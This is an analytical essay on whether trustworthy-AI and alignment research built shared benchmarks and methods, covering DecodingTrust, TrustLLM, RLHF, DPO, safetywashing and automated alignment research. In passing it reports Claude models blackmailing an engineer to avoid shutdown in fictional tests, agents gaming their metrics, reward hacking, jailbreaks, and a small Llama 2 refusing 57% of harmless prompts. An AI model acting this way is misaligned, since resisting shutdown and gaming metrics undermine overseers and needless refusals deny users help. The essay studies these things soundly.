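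## Did trustworthy AI produce benchmarks that developers use?

Researchers have turned some of the pillars of trustworthy AI into large test suites for language models, but there is little sign that the leading developers report results on them. Researchers do reuse some of the narrower tests in the suites, but two tests with the same name can measure such different things that their scores aren't comparable.

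### From pillars to test suites

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, from eight "perspectives": toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness, machine ethics (whether a model can recognise immoral actions) and three kinds of robustness. Each perspective had several tasks. The privacy tasks tested whether the models would reveal email addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection that language models train on, and whether they would leak personal details from earlier in a conversation.

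Many tasks had two versions, one with ordinary instructions and one with "jailbreaking" instructions, which try to make a model ignore its rules. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. GPT-4 may have been more vulnerable because it followed instructions more precisely, including bad ones.

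Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TRUSTLLM*, reviewed 500 papers and chose eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. Depending on the task, they measured accuracy, the share of attacks that succeeded, or how often a model refused to answer. According to the conference version of the paper, simple scripts or a trained classifier graded some answers, and GPT-4 or ChatGPT graded others. GPT-4 was also one of the 16 models being tested.

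The suite tests only six of the eight dimensions, because transparency and accountability were too difficult to benchmark. Suites send prompts to a model and grade the replies, which can't establish what data a company used or who will answer for a mistake. *DecodingTrust* doesn't test these two dimensions either. Of the seven requirements in the EU guidelines, the suites mainly cover robustness, privacy and fairness, which researchers can study by prompting a model. They have no tests of human oversight or environmental impact.

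Transparency, one of the missing principles, can be measured if researchers grade a company's documents instead of its model's answers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and what happens after release. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

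Researchers built on one another's datasets more than on one another's definitions of trustworthiness. The two suites both use older datasets, including the Enron emails, ETHICS (moral judgements) and AdvGLUE (language tasks with deliberately misleading changes to the wording). But Sun and colleagues made their own categories of trustworthiness for *TrustLLM* because they considered earlier ones incomplete or full of overlapping subcategories. *XTRUST* (2024) then used ten categories, including illegal activity and hallucination, for 2,359 test items in each of ten languages. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) went back to the six dimensions that *TrustLLM* had tested.

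### What does a toxicity score mean?

Toxicity is a good example of the problem because it sounds like a single, measurable property. To test it, Wang and colleagues asked each model to continue text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, an existing collection of about 100,000. They used 1,200 of the openings most likely to produce toxic text and 1,200 harmless ones.

For each opening, they collected 25 continuations, and an automated tool called Perspective API scored each one from 0 to 1 for toxicity. They then calculated two figures:

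- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all the openings.
- Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

On the toxic openings, GPT-4's toxicity probability was 31% with ordinary instructions and 100% with jailbreaking instructions. This is the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, so 31% can result from a much lower rate of toxic continuations. If each continuation independently had a 1.5% chance of being toxic, the chance that all 25 were harmless would be 0.985²⁵, or about 0.69, and about 31% of openings would produce at least one toxic continuation. A test with one continuation per opening would give 1.5% for the same model.

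*TrustLLM* puts toxicity under safety, alongside jailbreaks, misuse and "exaggerated safety" (refusing harmless requests). Its summary ranks the models on each task. A rank depends on which other models are in the comparison, and it can't be converted into a percentage like GPT-4's 31%. The suites also define toxicity differently. If a jailbreak makes a model write something offensive, *DecodingTrust* counts this as toxicity, while *TrustLLM* has a separate task for jailbreaks.

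Refusals can also make toxicity scores misleading. Wang and colleagues had language models write a new set of openings that were more toxic than the originals. GPT-4's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.38 to 0.24 on these, probably because it refused to continue more of them. A model that refused every request would score very well on this measure but be useless. *TrustLLM*'s test of exaggerated safety would detect such a model because it measures how often models refuse harmless prompts. A small version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 57% of them.

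Stanford HAI describes a third approach, in which Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 models on how well they avoided toxicity. The same small Llama 2 model scored highest, at 0.98, meaning it was the most likely to refuse toxic prompts. Higher scores are better on this scale, unlike expected maximum toxicity, for which a jailbroken GPT-4 received a very poor 0.94.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, classified papers instead of testing models. They moved toxicity again, this time to "fairness and bias", because toxic text may target marginalised groups. Their instructions put harmful content under "machine ethics and safety" and jailbreaks under "robustness". One of the papers, *PBI-Attack*, has both "jailbreak" and "toxicity maximization" in its title. Gupta and colleagues cite it as robustness research in one passage and discuss it as safety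 research in another.

| Source | Where toxicity belongs | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A perspective of its own | Toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations; lower is better |
| Sun and colleagues | Safety | Rank among the models tested |
| Cecchini and colleagues | Scored separately from robustness and accuracy | Tendency to refuse toxic prompts; higher is better |
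| Gupta and colleagues | Fairness and bias | Number of papers |

Treating two toxicity scores as comparable because they share a name is another case of the jingle fallacy. The scores are comparable only if they were produced with the same prompts, the same number of responses per prompt, the same scoring tool and the same rule for handling refusals. Agreeing on which pillar toxicity belongs to would not settle any of these choices.

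### Did the label guide research?

Gupta and colleagues studied all 144 papers in the 2021 to 2026 proceedings of the Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP). The workshop has always had "trustworthy" in its name and grew from 8 papers to 41, so it is a reasonable place to look for the label's influence. The researchers took most of their categories from *TrustLLM* and *DecodingTrust*, merged some, and added explainability, which neither suite tests. A paper could belong to more than one category.

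| Category | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Truthfulness went from no papers to the largest category, mainly because of research on language models that make things up. Explainability nearly disappeared and then returned in 2026, mostly as mechanistic interpretability, but it made up a smaller share of the workshop's papers that year (13 of 41) than in 2021 (five of eight).

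Some of these counts are uncertain. Gupta and colleagues report 11 papers on explainability and 8 on ethics and safety in their discussion of 2026, but 13 and 9 in their table. The classification is also unreliable in places. One author labelled every paper from its title and abstract, two language models did the same, and the author then settled the disagreements. Before that last step, the author's agreement with the two models on "machine ethics and safety" was only 0.53 and 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, compared with at least 0.64 for every other category.

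Gupta and colleagues also report that the models matched the author on more than 90% of individual decisions. But only 20 of the 144 papers ended up under "machine ethics and safety", so a model that never used this label would have matched the final labels 86% of the time. Kappa corrects for this imbalance. Since no second person labelled the papers, the low kappa could reflect a vague category or models that were bad at applying it. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to overlap between the concepts, which is plausible for a category that merges two of *TrustLLM*'s dimensions. The jump from three papers to nine in 2026 may therefore partly reflect how the papers were labelled.

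Gupta and colleagues think new models, more than the idea of trustworthy AI, led researchers to these topics. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the next edition of the workshop had 28 papers, up from 8, including six each on truthfulness, robustness and privacy. They warn that every new capability produces "another disconnected line of trust research rather than cumulative theoretical progress". The team includes many of the workshop's organisers, who had no obvious reason to understate its achievements.

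The case for ChatGPT is strong, but the pattern is harder to establish for later years because developers release models so often that any change of topic will come soon after a release. Gupta and colleagues also identified the pattern in hindsight, from only four examples.

The mix of topics at TrustNLP was much the same as in 2,169 papers from four general conferences on language processing, which suggests that researchers would have studied hallucinations and jailbreaks without a workshop on trustworthiness. However, the conference papers were chosen by searching titles for words such as "bias", "jailbreak" and "hallucination". These words match the categories used in the comparison, so the search method produced some of the similarity.

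The suites may still have influenced how researchers describe the field, since Gupta and colleagues adapted the suites' categories for their workshop study. But this is weak evidence that outsiders adopted the categories, because Kai-Wei Chang worked on both that study and *TrustLLM*.

### What developers report

The clearest evidence on adoption comes from two tables in the AI Index. They show which benchmarks developers reported results on for seven leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. One table covers nine capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and programming, and the other covers nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI.

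The developers filled 36 of the 63 possible entries in the capability table but only five of 63 in the responsible AI table, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Even capability reporting is less uniform than Stanford HAI's description of a "shared standard" implies, since Grok 4.1 has no entries in either table.

Most of the nine responsible AI benchmarks on Stanford HAI's list are narrow. BBQ, for example, measures social bias, and SimpleQA measures whether a model answers factual questions correctly. The list includes neither *DecodingTrust* nor *TrustLLM*, which suggests that these suites haven't become a normal part of launching a model. Developers may still have used them, because Stanford HAI chose which benchmarks to list and a company can run a test without publishing the result.

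Stanford HAI notes that developers also run internal evaluations, hire people to attack their models, and test for alignment, but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. An in-house test can be better than a public one, because a company can adapt it to a new model and keep the questions out of the training data. But if two companies each report that their model refuses 99% of harmful requests, nobody can tell which model is safer unless the requests were equally difficult. Such results fail the second test of accumulation, which requires common tests. The tables include no models released after 2025, so they don't show whether reporting has improved since.

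Stanford HAI also concludes that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. Much of its coverage of privacy and fairness instead scores countries on their laws and programmes. A country could pass an excellent privacy law while its chatbots leaked more private information. Standardising is difficult partly because fairness depends on context, so a measure that works for a hiring tool may be wrong for a medical one.

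The data on truthfulness are better, and Stanford HAI describes evaluation in this area as maturing. But a "hallucination rate" can still mean quite different things. On one leaderboard, which measures how often models add false information when they summarise documents, an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 has a rate of 5.3%. On another, which uses 6,000 questions about subjects such as law and health, DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate of 82%. Stanford HAI warns that the two scales aren't comparable, but people will often see the numbers without the warning and could misjudge how reliable the model is.

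Comparable results are scarce even though there is plenty of research. Stanford HAI counted 1,521 papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024 and 329 in 2019. At the four of these conferences that cover AI in general, about 8% of papers were on responsible AI, a share Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. Much of the increase therefore reflects the growth of AI research as a whole.

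Security and safety was the largest topic in 2025, with 641 papers, 23% more than the year before. It added the most papers, and Stanford HAI calls it the fastest-growing topic on that basis, but papers on privacy grew by a larger percentage, 33%, from a smaller base. All these counts are approximate because they rely on keywords.

### Safety tests run by outsiders

If developers won't report results on a common test, other people can run one on their models. HELM Safety, a Stanford University project, gives models from many developers the same five tests and averages the scores. The tests include BBQ; HarmBench, which covers harassment and misinformation; and XSTest, which covers the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. HELM Safety is a better example of accumulation than another list of dimensions, because it reuses other people's tests and applies them to every model in the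 same way.

HELM Safety's main problem is that it has become too easy. All 21 models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's chart scored between 0.84 and 0.98, and the best of them did no better than the best model from 2024. Stanford HAI suggests that the tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to separate the leading models.

Results from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, suggest that high scores on safety benchmarks don't mean that models are safe in general. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent". Leading systems mostly received "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but nearly every system's score fell when testers tried to jailbreak it, in some cases by a full grade or more.

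AILuminate is still of limited use to someone choosing a model. The jailbreak test was a trial version, and the systems are numbered instead of named in its published results. The results that do name systems include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about two years old when the 2026 report appeared. A company buying a chatbot in 2026 would learn that jailbreaks are a common weakness, but not which current product resists them best.

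### Tools and quality marks

Besides benchmarks, developers can put principles into practice with tools such as software, checklists and training courses, which the OECD lists in a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) examined all 938 entries as of July 2025 and found that transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools addressed explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability, and training materials were the least common type.

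The scarcity of explainability tools is surprising, given the thousands of papers on the subject and the popularity of free software such as SHAP. Papademas and colleagues suggest that complex models are technically difficult to explain, but they also mention that the line between explainability and transparency is unclear. This unclear line may account for much of the gap. A SHAP package listed under transparency in the catalogue would count as a transparency tool, even though it explains predictions. Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without checking them, so they can't rule this out.

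The catalogue also had 24 trust or quality marks, which certify that an AI system or organisation meets certain standards. Most focus more on testing a finished system or monitoring it in use than on how developers design it and collect its data. As a result, if a hospital trains a model on records that leave out most of its older patients, an auditor may discover the omission only after the hospital has paid for the model.

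A catalogue can show that tools are available, but not that anyone uses them. A survey by McKinsey and the AI Index is more informative about companies, although it left out China and relied on self-reports. In 2025, 33% of the organisations surveyed said that NIST's framework influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The EU's data protection law was named by 60%, while the share naming the OECD's principles fell from 21% to 16%.

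These figures suggest that businesses use frameworks mainly as guides to management and legal compliance. A company can follow NIST's framework by appointing a risk manager and documenting its decisions, without running any test that another company has used. The OECD could get better evidence of whether the tools are used by asking their makers for download numbers, and by asking the organisations behind the 24 marks how many systems have been submitted and how many have failed.

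## Did alignment research accumulate methods and measures?

Alignment research has accumulated methods better than measures. Much of today's chatbot training developed from a technique used in 2017 to teach simulated robots to do backflips, and researchers have since fixed several of its faults. But about half of the popular safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, so a rising score may not mean that alignment has improved.

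### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. That works for a game with a score, but nobody has a formula for scoring how well a robot scrambles an egg, and a robot trained on a rough formula may learn to score highly without making edible eggs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare pairs of video clips of the program's behavior, each one or two seconds long. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which clip people would choose, and the program learned to get high scores from the reward model.

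The reward model gives each clip a score, *r*, and converts the scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer clip 1 = exp(*r*₁) ÷ (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and an option that scores 1.1 higher than the other has a 75% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. About an hour of human comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

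The basic ideas came from earlier work. The formula comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, and Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the approach of Akrour and colleagues, who had used it on much simpler tasks in 2012. Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks. They also kept collecting comparisons during training, which stopped the program from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Other researchers later built a benchmark, *B-Pref* (2021), on the same method.

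In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model learned their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from a small InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

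This training made GPT-3 worse at some standard language tasks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original next-word training back in. InstructGPT also wrote less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not human values in general.

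### Replacing the labels, then the reward model

Anthropic used similar training and found a different fault. Its assistant often dodged controversial questions, because the people rating its replies had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human ratings of harm with AI ratings based on about ten written principles.

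The model drafts a reply to a harmful request, criticises the draft according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. A model trained on the rewritten replies then produces pairs of new replies, and an AI judge picks the better of each pair. These choices and human ratings of helpfulness train the reward model, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Ten written principles are easier to understand than the combined effect of tens of thousands of ratings, which nobody can summarise.

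Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to an older one trained on human ratings of harm. However, Bai and colleagues had told them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the raters whose judgments trained the older assistant had rewarded evasiveness. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change in how replies were judged.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of the separate reward model. Standard training looks for a balance between earning a high reward and staying close to the original model. A number called β sets how strongly the original model holds the new one back. Earlier researchers had already worked out the best balance:

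new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β).

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a polite reply or a rude one, and people prefer the polite reply 75% of the time. The gap in reward is then 1.1. If β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of politeness by exp(1.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 9, so the trained model should be polite 90% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues ran this calculation backwards. If training has moved a model from 50% polite to 90% polite, its implied reward gap is 0.5 × ln 9, or 1.1, which means people should prefer the polite reply 75% of the time. Researchers can therefore adjust the language model directly until its implied preferences match the ones people expressed. This approach, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reinforcement learning, and in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters it did at least as well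 as the standard method.

Other researchers quickly adopted direct preference optimisation (DPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the derivation and reviews later work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to make language models less power-seeking, and 95% of the agents' methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO.

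### What laboratories do now

By 2025, Anthropic's models had begun to work as agents that use tools, but nearly all of their safety training still consisted of chats. In a fictional test, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried using the company's reward model to select better training examples for such situations, but this worked worse than using a simple AI judge. They think the reward model was poor at evaluating how agents behave.

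Anthropic now trains Claude in three steps. The first uses documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The second uses example conversations that explain the reasons for good behaviour, and the third is reinforcement learning in varied settings. In 2022, the constitution was mainly a set of instructions for judging replies, but it has since become training material.

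In OpenAI's related method, deliberative alignment, a model learns the text of the company's safety rules and reasons about them before answering. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists it alongside a follow-up that stress-tests the method against scheming. Both companies have thus moved some guidance from ratings into written rules, as constitutional AI did.

### How much depended on the word "alignment"?

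The mathematics didn't depend on the label "alignment". The preference formula is decades older, and researchers had published work on learning from human ratings well before the label became popular. Ouyang and colleagues also cite pre-2020 work that used human feedback to improve translation and dialogue.

The label probably did affect who worked on the problem. Christiano and colleagues mention concerns about "misalignment" as a motivation, and InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. A company selling access to a language model would eventually have wanted it to follow instructions anyway, but a team with that job may have achieved this sooner. By contrast, Rafailov and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, present their method largely as a way to control what language models do.

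### Four lists of problems

Several frameworks appeared while these methods were developing:

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists harmful side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift.
- *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) asks for assistants that are helpful, honest and harmless.
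- *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.
- *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the RICE scheme: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat alignment and robustness as separate parts of safety, while Ji and colleagues' RICE framework treats robustness as a part of alignment. The frameworks for trustworthy AI have similarly inconsistent categories. RICE came after constitutional AI and DPO, so it can't have inspired either.

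"Helpful, honest, harmless" had the clearest effect on practice. Ouyang and colleagues took their criteria from it, and Anthropic still calls part of its training data "HHH". It also came with a test in which a model picked the better of two replies in each of 221 conversations. Models were soon right more than 90% of the time, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder comparisons. This is a good example of researchers replacing a test that had become too easy. The framework's uptake is weaker evidence of adoption by outsiders, because Amanda Askell worked on the original paper, InstructGPT, constitutional AI and *Teaching Claude Why*.

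Research on the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) developed unevenly. Reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, became a sustained research programme with several benchmarks. Distributional shift, where a system meets situations unlike its training data, also has many tests, but machine-learning researchers were studying it long before 2016.

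Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people struggle to check, took longer to become an experimental subject. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says it has been discussed largely in theory. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a measurable version, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's supervision. They report that AI agents did better at this research than people.

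Safe exploration and side effects seem to have the weakest record. Researchers built simulated worlds to test them, but neither is among the ten failures that Chen and colleagues chose as widely studied and plausible in a deployed model. Anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), both on the 2021 list, also lagged. A 2024 study that Hendrycks co-wrote left them out because they had no well-established benchmarks.

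### Does a higher safety score mean a safer model?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the best aligned in the world. Checking this claim would require an alignment test that a model can't pass just by being more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks meet this requirement.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Models that do well on one usually do well on the others, so the researchers could use a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine the 12 scores into a single capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

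Suppose five models have these ranks, where 5 is best:

| Model | Capability | Safety test 1 | Safety test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6*S* ÷ (*n*³ − *n*), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. *S* is 2 for test 1, which gives a correlation of 0.9, and 14 for test 2, which gives 0.3. The models' capability therefore predicts most of the ranking on test 1 but little of the ranking on test 2.

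Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. In the results below, higher scores mean greater safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used to study scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
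| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better score on TruthfulQA and describe this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also say that some safety research commits the jangle fallacy by giving capability a second name. The finding affects the trustworthiness suites too, because *DecodingTrust* and *TrustLLM* both use ETHICS and AdvGLUE, whose correlation with capability was 0.66.

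Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. This advice is sensible and easy to follow. Their data give much less support to their conclusion that theoretical arguments about alignment are a "counterproductive" guide to research, because a theory can identify a real danger even if the first benchmark for it is poor.

The benchmarks that Ren and colleagues found to correlate with capability may still be useful. If more capable models really repeat fewer falsehoods, they are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers should then work on problems that scaling won't solve. That is a good argument about where to spend effort, but in making it they concede that the benchmark can measure something real.

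A benchmark's scores can also rise with capability across different models and still fairly test a training method. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. Both had the same architecture and differed only in InstructGPT's training on human feedback, so model size can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant helps, but warn that researchers often ignore such norms once a benchmark becomes popular.

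The correlations also depend on which models were tested. The 26 included one with half a billion parameters and another with 70 billion, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations, just as height predicts basketball skill much better in the general population than among professionals. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers may differ for current ones.

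Ren and colleagues are also rather lenient towards the weapons benchmark. Its correlation with capability is −0.88, about as strong as QuALITY's but in the opposite direction. More capable models tend to score worse, so a company could improve its score by building a less capable one.

### Training for the test

Kutasov and colleagues found another way a safety score can mislead. They measured how often a Claude model misbehaved in three fictional scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

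But training this close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. It made the test less useful for detecting misalignment without making the model much safer in general. A very different set of examples, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, matched the improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data and did best on the audits.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

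Chen and colleagues' results appear to show the opposite. Their AI agents trained small models to do well on safety benchmarks, and the models also improved on other tests. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each, they tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks without making the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

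The main measure was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model starts at 0.4 out of 1 and reaches 0.7, it has closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

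Each of the ten failures had an additional benchmark that the agents never saw, and their top method improved the score on it every time. In automated audits, models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure. However, when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The number of benchmarks largely reconciles the two studies, since a narrow fix is less likely to satisfy several varied tests.

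The same project includes an unusually direct test of accumulation. The agents normally began with a survey of earlier research on the failure. In one set of runs on sycophancy, they closed 29% of the gap with the survey and 21% without it. In another comparison, they closed 23% when they could read one another's results and 17% when they could not. Each condition had only one run, so these differences could be due to chance.

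The agents also beat 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs and received credit for the best of about 150 attempts.

### Problems without a score

The agents' success depended on good benchmarks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing but false arguments that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Agents can game even a clear metric, so their runs need monitoring. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a lucky score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a knowledgeable researcher who missed that an agent had spent part of a run gaming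 its metric.

A researcher's choice of problem is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to rate 135 AI-written research proposals. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of safety proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave the two clearly different scores. Baig and colleagues compared these choices with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and estimated agreement at 77%. That figure applies only to the clearest cases, not to safety proposals in general. It is also based on just 85 pairs, so it could easily be off by nine percentage points. The best AI model agreed with the chosen answers 60%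 of the time.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this, since researchers had 90 minutes before the discussions to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal.

More time might have removed some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of it to researchers misreading a proposal and 9% to their not knowing about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. A further 21% came from differences in how researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success, and no experiment can settle those differences.

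## Do safety and ethics researchers build on each other's work?

AI safety researchers mainly study how capable systems could fail or escape control, while AI ethics researchers mainly study social harms and justice. The two groups seldom discuss each other's positions and seem to write few papers together. Nobody seems to have counted the citations between them, so it is harder to tell how much they use each other's results.

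### Who writes with whom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from 12 venues, mostly large conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. They labeled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and labeled the other 9.5% mixed. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

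The main finding is that 83.1% of co-author links joined two people on the same side. This share is the network's homophily. The network had 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, a split of 55% to 45%. If these people had paired up at random, only about half of the pairs would have matched, because both would be from safety 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55) and both from ethics 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45).

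However, this calculation leaves out the 2,328 mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, which includes only people with at least two papers. The 83.1% figure must include them. Pure safety authors have written only pure safety papers and pure ethics authors only pure ethics papers, so they can't have written a paper together, and a network of only pure authors would have a homophily of 100%. The 17% of links that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned to one side or the other. Their separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) also add up exactly if every author has a side. They don't explain how they assigned mixed authors to a side.

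The rule for classifying authors who have worked on both safety and ethics could change the result a lot. Suppose one author's papers contain six safety keywords and five ethics keywords, and a colleague's contain five and six. If each author is assigned to the side with more keywords, a paper they write together counts as a rare collaboration between the two communities, though they work on nearly the same mixture of topics. If both had six safety keywords and five ethics keywords, their paper would count as evidence that the communities are separate. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but by their own labels most of these authors had worked on both.

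Another problem is that Roytburg and Miller label authors as safety or ethics researchers using the same papers that link them to each other. Suppose everyone writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and authors belong to the side with more of their papers. Two people who share one safety paper each have a three-quarters chance of ending up in safety. They land on the same side with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, even though nobody prefers their own side. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the authors' labels. Shuffling would give 50% here, so the extra 12.5 points would look like a preference.

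Some real preference for co-authors in the same field probably remains. But researchers in any subject tend to write with people who share their interests. The study doesn't compare safety and ethics with another pair of specialities, such as computer vision and language processing, so it can't show that they are unusually far apart.

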